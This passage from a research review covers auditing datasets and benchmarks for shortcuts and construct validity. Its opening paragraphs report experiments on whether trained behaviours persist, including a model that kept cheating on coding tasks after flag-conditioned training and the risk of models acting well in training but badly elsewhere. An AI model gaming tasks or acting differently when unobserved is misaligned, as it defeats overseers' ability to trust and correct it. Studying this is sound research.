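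Flags gave the most consistent results. A typical prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if a flag was 0 and formally otherwise, and the flag was 0 throughout training. Afterwards, the model usually wrote like a child even when the flag was 1. Mixing ordinary instruction-following examples into training did not prevent this. The model kept writing in the training style much less often when the prompts had no flag and requested one style in training and another in the test.

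One reason may be a penalty on large weights. Suppose a model's output includes the term *w* × flag. If the flag is always 0 in training, *w* has no effect on the output, and the penalty shrinks it to 0. The flag then has no effect when it changes to 1. But this doesn't explain why the same training leaves so many other unused abilities intact. Riché and Warncke's fixed instructions had nearly the opposite effect, since their model came to depend on a constant phrase.

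Variety in the training data can influence which rule a model learns, even when both rules fit the data. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on sequences in which particular tokens always had particular roles, so a model could learn either those associations or the abstract rule. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the roles were reversed in the test. Models trained with a larger vocabulary succeeded, although the associations were just as reliable in their training data.

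The results for flags raise the possibility that, when a model behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, further training on the good behaviour would also remove the bad. That would help safety training, but the evidence comes from models that switched languages or styles on request, not from models pursuing a hidden goal. Small changes in wording could also reverse the result. In one experiment, a flag indicated whether a model should cheat on coding tasks, and training with the flag set to "cheat" led it to cheat even when the flag was off. Rewording the test prompt largely prevented this.

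The researchers found no theory that predicted which behaviours would survive training. They warn that if the same few tokens always mark the difference between training and use, an experiment may make unwanted behaviour look unusually easy to remove. They recommend repeating such tests with paraphrased prompts. A real model might recognise training from many varied signs, which is closer to the language tags that the model continued to follow. Harm can also arise without any bad examples in the training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports misaligned answers after training on data that was aligned in its original context.

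## Checking a dataset for shortcuts

A designer who wants only one rule to fit a dataset has to find the shortcuts that nobody planned. When the rules come from a small formal language, a program can list the others that fit, but with pictures and text the designer usually has to look for them. Some checks need only the data and take minutes. Others need a trained network, and they show what that network learned, not every rule the data allows. The quick checks should come first, because any change to the data means training the network again.

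### Simple statistics, alone and in pairs

The designer starts by listing simple properties of the inputs, such as the number of objects, the average brightness or the length of the text, and measures how well each one predicts the label by itself. For each value of a property, the best guess is the label that most often goes with it. If there are two equally common labels, guesses based on a useless property are right about 50% of the time, and a clearly higher accuracy means the property is a cue.

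Generated datasets often fail this check. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined two benchmarks that use templates to generate questions about pictures and videos. In one, more than half of the counting questions had the answer 2. The other asks which object is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involved them, while bookcases were never the closer object in the 42 questions that involved them.

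A high score can also be luck. With 48 items and balanced labels, a property set by coin flips has about an 11% chance of predicting 30 or more labels correctly. A larger sample from the generator shows whether the generator caused the high score. Even if it did not, a learner trained on those 48 items can exploit the coincidence, so the designer should redraw them.

The same count works for pairs of properties and finds cues that neither property carries alone. Twenty properties make 190 pairs, some of which may be the intended rule, such as the shapes of the two objects in a same-or-different task. Brown and colleagues combine many properties at once by training a random forest (a large set of decision trees), which takes seconds and ranks the properties by usefulness. They also warn that a carelessly defined property can contain the answer. A property contains the answer if shuffling the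 labels of the held-out items changes its value for any of them.

These checks cannot detect a cue that is missing from the list. For example, the cue in Funke and colleagues' outline pictures was a short segment with a loose end, which few designers would think to count.

### Withholding part of the input

A partial-input test can check for shortcuts without a list of suspected ones. The designer removes the part of the input that the intended rule needs, trains a new learner on the rest, and sees whether it beats the best constant guess.

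Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did this in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* with several reading tests, including the 20 generated tasks of bAbI. They replaced either the questions or the passages with random ones and trained the same kind of network each time. With real passages but random questions, the network scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. The table gives some of the most striking results, along with those for SQuAD, a reading test with questions written by people.

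| Task | Whole input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 3 | 39% | 22% | 60% |
| bAbI 7 | 94% | 48% | 85% |
| bAbI 13 | 94% | 18% | 94% |
| bAbI 18 | 93% | 91% | 53% |
| bAbI 20 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| SQuAD | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% |

These figures are old and depend on the networks of the time. On task 3, the network did better without the question than with it, so it used the question poorly, as well as often being able to answer correctly without it. But if a network gets everything right on task 20 without the question, that task doesn't require the question.

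Recent datasets still contain shortcuts. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines datasets that test whether a model detects that a question about a picture has no answer. In one, the designers made questions unanswerable by removing answer options, and a classifier given only the text separated them perfectly from the answerable questions. In another, the designers masked part of the picture, and a classifier given only the picture also separated the two groups perfectly.

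Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, tested 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks for shortcuts. They first gave a model only the answer options, then added the question, then the other items in the benchmark, and finally pictures. On 35 benchmarks, a model that saw no frames of the video scored within five percentage points of one that saw the video. Some of these benchmarks were so hard that even the model that saw the video scored close to chance. But on one of the 115, a model given only the options scored 63 percentage points above chance.

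The learner needs to train on the reduced data, because testing a model without this training can miss differences between datasets. Brown and colleagues gave a language model the text of two visual benchmarks without the pictures, and it scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions of both, no better than guessing. They then trained it on four fifths of each benchmark and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the parts. Its score rose to 39% on the benchmark made from templates but only to 30% on the other, whose builders had selected questions that require the picture.

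### Why passing proves little

A dataset can pass every partial-input test and still have a trivial shortcut. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built one from the sentence pairs of SNLI. They added a meaningless code word to each sentence, and the two code words together determined whether the label was "follows", "contradicts" or "neither":

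| Code word in first sentence | B in second | D in second | F in second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | follows | neither | contradicts |
| C | contradicts | follows | neither |
| E | neither | contradicts | follows |

Each code word appears once with every label, so neither sentence's code word helps predict the label on its own. A learner given both code words can memorise the nine combinations without using the sentences.

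Real data contain weaker versions of this. A network that saw only the second sentence of ordinary SNLI pairs got 70.1% right. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the first sentence, it reached 74.6%, solving about 15% of the items it had previously failed. For example, it now correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction because the first sentence ended in "camera", and children near a camera are usually smiling in the training data.

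### A learner too weak for the task

A deliberately weak learner sees the whole input but can't represent the intended rule. Funke and colleagues gave outline pictures to such a learner, a network that could see only small patches. Song and colleagues gave models the frames of each video in random order, which hides the order of events. Across 51 benchmarks, the models kept a median 96% of their normal accuracy. They kept more than 90% on six of 15 benchmarks whose designers claimed to test reasoning about time.

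A weak learner's score is evidence of a shortcut only if it exceeds the best score that learner could get on clean data, which may be well above chance. Suppose the label is "yes" when a word names the shape in a picture, and the four combinations of two words and two shapes are equally common. A learner that gives each property a separate weight and adds up the weights can't represent this rule. It can still get three of the four combinations right by answering "yes" only when both the word and the shape are "circle", so a score of 75% is no evidence of a shortcut.

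If you check a dataset with a weak learner, you can also underestimate the problem. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses artificial data with two features, one that predicts the label more reliably and one that is easier for a network to pick up. Linear models, which add up weighted features, showed relatively little bias towards the easier feature, but adding one hidden layer was enough to produce that bias.

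### Matched pairs and contrast sets

Matched pairs are a demanding test of a trained network because a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. A network that ignores the difference between the two inputs gets half the items right but no pairs, and random guessing between two labels gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to ten existing language datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well made small edits to test items, usually changing the right answer. An item's edited versions form its contrast set.

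| Task | Original items | Edited items | Original and all its edits right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Statements about two photographs | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

The edited items were not much harder for people, whose scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where Gardner and colleagues tested this. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues advise against automating the edits, because a program that can edit an item so that its right answer changes usually has to be able to do the task. In a toy dataset, the generator already contains the rule, so it can produce matched pairs with almost no extra work.

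Later benchmarks apply the same scoring at a larger scale. Minimal Video Pairs, described in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), has 55,000 questions about nearly identical videos with different right answers. In 2025, the best model scored 40.2%, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing. *IBBench-Light* (2026) tests whether a language model follows an instruction in a text when it should and otherwise only processes it as text. Mistral got 102 of the 144 items of one kind right and 92 of the 144 items of the other. With those totals, it could have gotten both items right in anywhere from 50 to 92 pairs, and it did so in 60.

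A contrast set can prove that a network has not learned the rule, but not that it has, because no set can include every possible edit. The edits can also introduce a cue. For example, if one sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, a language model may assign a higher probability to the first only because its words are more common. In *TatBLiMP* (2026), a set of such pairs in Tatar, each edit changes a single meaningful part of a word and leaves a real word, and a native speaker approved every pair. Sentence length matters too, and *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian set, cites evidence that adjusting for length and word frequency can change the results.

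### Inputs where the cue is wrong

The most direct test for a suspected cue uses inputs on which the cue and the intended rule give different answers. A network that follows the cue gets them all wrong, which is easier to interpret than a score near chance. *Measuring Decision-Scale Use in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses questions about which of two situations in a city is further above its own normal level, and includes 200 pairs in which the larger raw count is misleading. For example, O'Hare airport can have a higher count than a quiet district and still be below its own normal level. With multiple-choice questions, the designer can include the answer that the shortcut would give, so that choosing it points to the shortcut as the cause of the error. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) does this for 320 questions about long videos.

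The test covers only cues that somebody has thought of. A set in which the cue is always wrong also has its own shortcut, which is to reverse the cue. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) collects video clips in which the words suggest the wrong emotion, as in sarcasm. Models not trained on such clips scored far below chance, but a model that reads only the words scores 94.4% when its answers are reversed. As with edited examples, the designer should therefore mix in an equal number of items on which the cue is right.

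### A second generator

A second generator that implements the same intended rule in different code, preferably written by another person, can expose cues that nobody suspected, as SimpleLogic's two generators did for BERT. If a trained network scores lower on the new items, it may have learned a shortcut, but the items may also be harder or faulty. Training a fresh network on the second generator's items helps to distinguish these explanations, because a high score shows that the items are at least solvable.

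The test fails if both generators share a flaw. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* gives a medical example. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients used to train the networks it examines came from separate collections, so the networks could tell the collections apart instead of detecting the disease. According to the paper, the same shortcuts may also work on images from other hospitals, so an outside test set alone may not reveal them.

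### Whether highlighting tools find shortcuts

Highlighting tools estimate how much each pixel or word contributed to a network's answer. Researchers test these tools by planting a shortcut in the data, confirming that the network uses it, and checking whether the tool highlights it.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) inserted invented words into texts such as film reviews and made those words determine the label. The trained networks labelled almost every such text correctly, while networks trained on the original texts scored 50%. The table shows, for long film reviews, how many of the words each tool ranked highest were the inserted ones. "Sensitivity" measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word's internal code, and the other tool multiplies this reaction by the code. The LSTM is an older type of network.

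| Tool and network | One planted word | Two words that count only together | Two words whose order counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, BERT | 99% | 87% | 96% |
| Sensitivity, LSTM | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Sensitivity × code, BERT | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| Sensitivity × code, LSTM | 100% | 35% | 81% |

A tool that finds single words perfectly can miss most pairs, and one that works well on BERT can fail on another network. Bastings and colleagues also knew which words to look for, unlike a designer checking a new dataset.

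Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanation tools can reveal a shortcut that the designer doesn't know about. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. When the researchers knew what to look for, they could use the tools to find the tag and the stripes, but the tools did less well with the blur. On images without the planted signal, the tools' highlights gave no clear warning that a network relied on it. Some tools also highlighted the signal for networks that did not use it. In a study with 200 people, none of the tools helped participants who had not been told about possible signals.

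Results since then are mixed. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) compares a network's reliance on text and on pictures with its normal reliance on each. At one setting, the method detected 81% of planted text shortcuts and raised false alarms in 4% to 7% of normal cases. But *Hide and Seek* (2026) finds no significant link between how much networks rely on real content and their scores from TCAV, a tool that measures the influence of chosen concepts.

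Highlights in the right place are weak evidence that a network works as intended. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested training methods that push networks to highlight relevant parts of a picture. The highlights improved by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, adds that a network can use the correct region but the wrong feature within it. If a highlight suggests that the network uses a certain cue, the designer should add that cue to other inputs and count how many answers change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to confirm that their networks relied on the planted signals.

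### A worked audit

Suppose a designer wants to test whether a small network can match a word to a shape. Each of 48 items shows the outline of one object and a question, "Circle?" or "Square?", and the label is "yes" if the object has that shape. Size and colour should be random, but one bug in the generator ties the size of squares to the question, and another makes most circles red and most squares blue.

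| Question and object | Label | Small | Large | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Circle?", circle | yes | 6 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| "Square?", circle | no | 6 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| "Circle?", square | no | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| "Square?", square | yes | 0 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The single-statistic check finds the size bug. Of the 24 large objects, 18 are labeled "yes", and of the 24 small ones, 18 are labeled "no", so size alone predicts 75% of the labels. The designer tries the quickest repair, discarding 12 large "yes" objects and 12 small "no" objects at random, which leaves six objects with each label at each size.

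Repeating the other checks shows that discarding items made the dataset worse. Two thirds of the large "yes" items were squares, so the designer discarded eight squares and only four circles. The same happened with the small "no" items. "Circle?" now has eight "yes" items and four "no" items, and "Square?" has the reverse. The table compares this version with the original and with two later repairs that keep all 48 items. The first repair balances the sizes in every group, and the second also balances the colours.

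| Check | Original | Items discarded | Sizes balanced | Colours balanced too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Question alone | 50% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Picture alone | 75% | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| Question and colour | 83% | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| Best rule that adds up weights | 88% | 83% | 75% | 75% |

With the sizes balanced, the dataset passes both partial-input tests, and the weak learner scores 75%, no more than it could on clean data. But a network can still get 40 of the 48 items right by matching "circle" to red and "square" to blue. Only the check on pairs detects this shortcut. Without that check, the eight items with a blue circle or a red square would have revealed the problem after training, because a network that relies on colour gets all eight wrong.

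Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in the template-based video benchmark, which lowered a trained model's score without video from 44.7 to 32.0. But they removed 86% of one type of question and 2% of another, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns in the answers. Song and colleagues therefore rerun all their tests after selecting items, replace any items that fail, and test again.

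The designer now trains a network on the last version. It gets every new item from the generator right, along with all 24 matched pairs, which were meant to differ only in shape. On 48 items from a second generator, it gets only 24 right, answering "no" to every "Circle?" and "yes" to every "Square?". The first drawing program outlined circles with lines three pixels wide and squares with lines two pixels wide, while the second makes every line two pixels wide. The network had been matching the question to the line width. The matched pairs didn't reveal this because they came from the first program, so the width changed along with the shape. A highlighting tool would have marked the outline, which a network that recognises shapes should also use.

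The designer adds line width to the list of properties, sets each item's width by coin flip and starts over. By chance, 15 of the 24 "yes" items and nine of the 24 "no" items have wide lines, so width alone predicts 63% of the labels. The designer then balances the widths within each group instead, reruns the checks and trains a new network, which correctly labels all the matched pairs and 47 of the 48 items from the second generator.

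A network could still pass every test in the sequence by memorising which amounts of ink belong to circles. Both programs draw circles and squares in the same two widths, and a circle's outline is 79% as long as that of a square of equal width. With two line thicknesses, there are only eight possible amounts of ink, four for each shape.

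## What a correct answer shows about the intended skill

After the shape audit, the designer wants to claim that the network can match a word to a shape. The network's score supports that claim to the extent that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the skill its designer says it measures.

The term "construct validity" comes from psychological testing. A construct is something that nobody can measure directly, such as reasoning ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Tests of the same construct should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should not (discriminant validity).

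Cognitive scientists also distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the general ability behind it. A learner can perform well without the competence, or have the competence and perform badly. In the eight-object world, a learner that follows the rule "red" under the flawed generator gets every item right even though it can't recognise a circle. If a learner does recognise every circle but writes "circle" where the scorer accepts only "yes", it is marked wrong on all of them.

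Right answers are therefore not enough to show that a learner has the intended skill. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) cites the psychologist Samuel Messick's 1995 requirement that the process behind an answer must involve the construct, meaning the skill being tested. The process inside a small network is hard to observe, but researchers can ask people and language models which rule they used.

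### Asking solvers to state their rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the 480 grid puzzles of ConceptARC, a hand-made predecessor of the generated puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*. ConceptARC has 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "above and below". The models had to return the transformed test grid and describe the transformation in words. They received the grids as images or as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. The human answers came from an earlier study in which people saw images.

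The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand. A rule was "intended" if it captured the designers' concept, "unintended" if it fit the demonstrations in some other way, and wrong if it didn't fit them. The table gives results for models that could also run Python code.

| Model | Right grid, text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
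| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People produced the right grid 73% of the time, but about 7% of those right grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. When given the tasks as text, o3 produced the right grid slightly more often than people did, but it gave both the right grid and the intended rule only about 55% of the time.

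With images, by contrast, the scores understate how often the models found the intended rule, because all three stated it more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, and about half of o3's answers contained a visual error of this kind. Without Python, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles from text and 5.6% from images. When Beger and colleagues accepted correct grids in the wrong layout, Claude's score on text without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%.

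### A rule about colour numbers

In one "above and below" puzzle, the solver has to notice which of two colours is out of place and extend it upwards. Given the text version, o3 extended "the largest non-zero colour" instead. The rule worked because the out-of-place colour happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations.

Such coincidences are common. If a designer draws two colours at random for each demonstration, the number order has a 50% chance of being the same in two demonstrations and a 25% chance in three. A person looking at the picture has no numbers to compare, so the text version can have rule ambiguity where the picture has none. One more demonstration with the order reversed would exclude the number rule.

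Whether an unintended rule gives the right answer is partly luck. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom shapes, Gemini sorted the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removed the first two. This fitted every demonstration but produced the wrong test grid. In a puzzle about finding the middle colour, Claude took the rarest colours and chose the one with the second-smallest number, which gave the right grid.

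### Whose error it is

Beger and colleagues describe these rules as different from the intended ones, not as incorrect. There is a good case for blaming the designer. Two rules fit all the examples Gemini was shown, and its answer was marked wrong because it failed to guess which one the designer had in mind.

The defence is that ARC puzzles come with an intended class of rules. François Chollet, who created the format, meant solvers to use simple combinations of basic ideas about objects, number and space. Rules based on the numbers that stand for colours fall outside that class. But whoever converts the pictures to text supplies those numbers, and could shuffle them between demonstrations so that their order no longer predicts anything.

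The designer can't be responsible for every rival rule, though. Some of the models' rules listed a separate case for each demonstration, and a list like that can be written for any set of demonstrations. It seems fair to blame the designer for a short rival rule that one more demonstration would exclude, and the solver for a rule that only restates the examples. Whoever is to blame, a correct grid produced by comparing colour numbers is not evidence that the solver understands "above".

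People might also use the numbers if they received number grids, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers had taken high scores on this text format as proof of humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails whatever people would do. That is a sound argument against the inference, but the difference between 27% and 7% could still reflect the format as well as the solver.

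The human figure is also uncertain because the earlier study collected rules only for correct grids, and about 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of them had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is an extreme assumption, since only about 9% of the rules that could be classified were unintended or wrong.

Sorting the rules also takes judgement, and four people who independently sorted 192 of them agreed on 85% on average. When the models tried 48 puzzles three times, their rules fell in the same category each time for only about 55% of the puzzles that could be compared, although the overall rates were stable. All three models have since been superseded, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

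A model's stated rule may not be the method it used, and this limit is the hardest to remove. In over 90% of cases, the rule correctly described the model's own grid, whether or not the grid was right. This makes the rules reasonable evidence, but two different rules can describe the same grid, and a model could work out a grid in one way and describe it in another.

### Testing one rule in several ways

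A solver that has learned a rule should be able to do more with it than answer one kind of question. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this with 400 public ARC puzzles. After seeing the demonstrations, a model had to do five things, each in a separate conversation:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
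- repair a pair that breaks it, without changing too much;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

Five models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual test, but passed all five new tests for only 21% to 58%. Each model's score dropped by 25 to 52 percentage points. The order of the models also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was 24 percentage points ahead of Kimi K2.5 on the usual test, but both passed all five new tests for about 38% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

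Part of the drop comes from requiring the model to pass more tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. To separate this effect from real gaps in understanding, Beger, Yi and Mitchell took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and gave it five more tests per trial. It failed at least one test in 25.5% of trials with one test of each kind, and in 20.2% of trials with five tests of a single kind. Varied tests find more failures, but this comparison suggests that repeating one kind of test would find most of them.

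They also looked at puzzles for which a model had written a program that passed the puzzle's own examples. When the model then made a mistake in another test, its answer matched its program's output only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected, because a wrong answer must disagree with a correct program. It is more informative that a model able to write the rule made such mistakes at all. Each test was a separate conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again every time, and it did not always succeed. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups.

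Extra tests can introduce new ambiguity. In one puzzle, each row of a 3 × 3 grid contains a grey cell whose position determines the row's new colour. One generator for this puzzle also makes wider grids divided into three regions. That extension fits the demonstrations, but nothing in them suggests it. When the researchers scored the models' programs on grids from this broader set of generators, accuracy fell to about 3%. Such a score mostly measures how much two designers' versions of the rules differ.

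For the same reason, a pair of grids that the benchmark marks as breaking the rule may follow another rule that fits the demonstrations. The five tests on the new puzzles also have no human score. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right grid, which checks only the usual test.

### Long tasks that need few steps

A dataset can also require more or less of a skill than it appears to. Some recent datasets test whether a language model can carry out long tasks in a terminal, where it types commands and reads the output. Their designers usually report length as the number of turns a model takes. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) replaces this number with two others. *Work* is the number of operations a task needs. *Depth* is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the model has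 to read the result of one before choosing the next.

Creating fifty user accounts is a lot of work, but a single script can do it in one turn. Fixing a program with an unknown fault takes at least two turns, one to see the error and one to correct it.

Huang and colleagues estimated each task's depth by trying turn limits from 1 to 80, which two models were told in advance, and recording the smallest limit at which either model succeeded. Of 296 solved tasks from four generated datasets, 278 (94%) needed at most three turns. In two of the datasets, nearly nine in ten needed only one, so the model could type every command without reading any output. One of those two datasets averaged 16.3 turns, according to its designers. Tasks that people had written or reviewed were not much deeper, with 94 of 105 passing within three turns.

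Among terminal tasks that people wrote or reviewed, other models passed those with greater depth less often, even when the tasks involved similar amounts of work. Having more turns was not linked to lower pass rates once depth was taken into account.

The 94% applies only to solved tasks. The researchers sampled 610 generated tasks but could not estimate the depth of the 314 that remained unsolved, which may well include deeper ones. The depth estimate can also be too low if a model passes under a tight limit by guessing a setting it should have looked up, or too high if the model is bad at combining commands. Huang and colleagues were also introducing their own dataset, which has a median depth of 40. Even so, success on most of the solved tasks is evidence that a model can write a good script, not that it can keep track of a long interaction.

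*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) would count this as a failure of *task validity*, which shortcuts and impossible tasks both violate. It treats faulty grading separately, as a failure of *outcome validity*. The terminal tasks can be graded perfectly and still be too shallow to support the claim.

### How often designers justify the claim

Most published benchmarks are larger and less controlled than toy datasets, but their designers face the same question. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. They found that 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Of the papers' definitions of the skill, 47.8% were contested, and only 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Constructed tasks appeared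 in 40.7% of the benchmarks, and complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10%. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so small differences between these figures mean little.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as their worked example. They consider it a generally valid measure of how well a model solves such problems, but are less comfortable with treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

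Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% test only known risks that the designers defined in advance, 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% use a single exchange with the model. Only 38% base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or standard. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) found that only two of eight coding benchmarks explicitly state which ability they measure. The researchers had to infer the ability from the tasks for the other six.

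These reviews count what designers wrote. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked for convergent and discriminant validity. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly as a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. The benchmarks may not separate the two skills, but the analysis does not correct for general ability, so the rankings may be similar because strong models are better at both.

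The result about format is more useful to a toy dataset designer. Benchmarks with the same kind of scoring tended to rank models alike, and sharing a kind of scoring predicted similar rankings better than being meant to measure the same thing did. A designer can check for an effect of format by putting the same items in two formats, for example by asking a learner both to label a circle and to pick the circle out of four shapes.

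Desai and colleagues also describe a wrong answer with two possible explanations. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. When asked who is strong, a model should reply that the text doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or just because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

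### From a toy score to a claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends deciding first whether a claim is about a criterion, roughly an outcome that can be measured directly, or about a construct. A toy dataset is very good for testing claims about a criterion. If a network labels 300 random new items correctly, its error rate on that generator is probably below 1%, because a network that got 1% of items wrong would have only a 5% chance of a perfect run. Any claim beyond this error rate needs other evidence.

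| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This network labels this generator's items correctly | A large random sample of new items |
| It does not rely on colour | Items on which colour and shape give different answers |
| Networks of this design can learn the intended rule | At least one trained network that passes tests against the likely rivals |
| Networks of this design can't learn it | A proof, or failures across many training methods and amounts of data |
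| Designs that do better here also do better on photographs | Scores for the same designs on photographs |
| A network uses this skill on photographs | Altered photographs on which the skill and other cues disagree |

The first four claims are about the learner on the toy task. One success shows that a design can learn something, but one failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a BERT that failed at logic puzzles, even though the same design could solve them with parameters set by hand. A failure may also come from the format, as with o3 and the images.

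The last two claims are about natural tasks, and a toy score alone supports neither. A network that can recognise shapes may still rely on texture in photographs because texture works well enough there. A better toy score also may not mean a better score elsewhere, as the results for bAbI showed. Researchers have to check for each skill whether a result transfers, and only 31.2% of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

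Even when a skill does transfer, the percentage usually won't, because a generator produces each kind of input as often as its designer chose. If natural inputs fall into the same kinds, the expected accuracy is

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *f*<sub>*k*</sub> *a*<sub>*k*</sub>

where *a*<sub>*k*</sub> is the accuracy on inputs of kind *k* and *f*<sub>*k*</sub> is how common that kind is in natural use. Yu and colleagues make a similar correction for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. On a benchmark, it failed to refuse 2.2% of harmful requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. Such requests made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of a large collection of real conversations, which gives one failure in about 90,000 requests for self-harm and one in about 15,000 for hate. The frequencies have to come from outside the benchmark, and the calculation assumes that real requests are as easy to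 refuse as the benchmark's.

A failure on a toy task can reveal more about natural tasks than a success does. For example, leading depth-estimation networks failed on Courtois and colleagues' rectangles, which casts doubt on what the networks' scores on photographs mean. But the networks had never seen plain rectangles in training, and the unfamiliar style could account for some of the errors. Training them further on a few rectangle pictures and testing them on new arrangements would help show whether they lack the skill or are only unfamiliar with this kind of picture.
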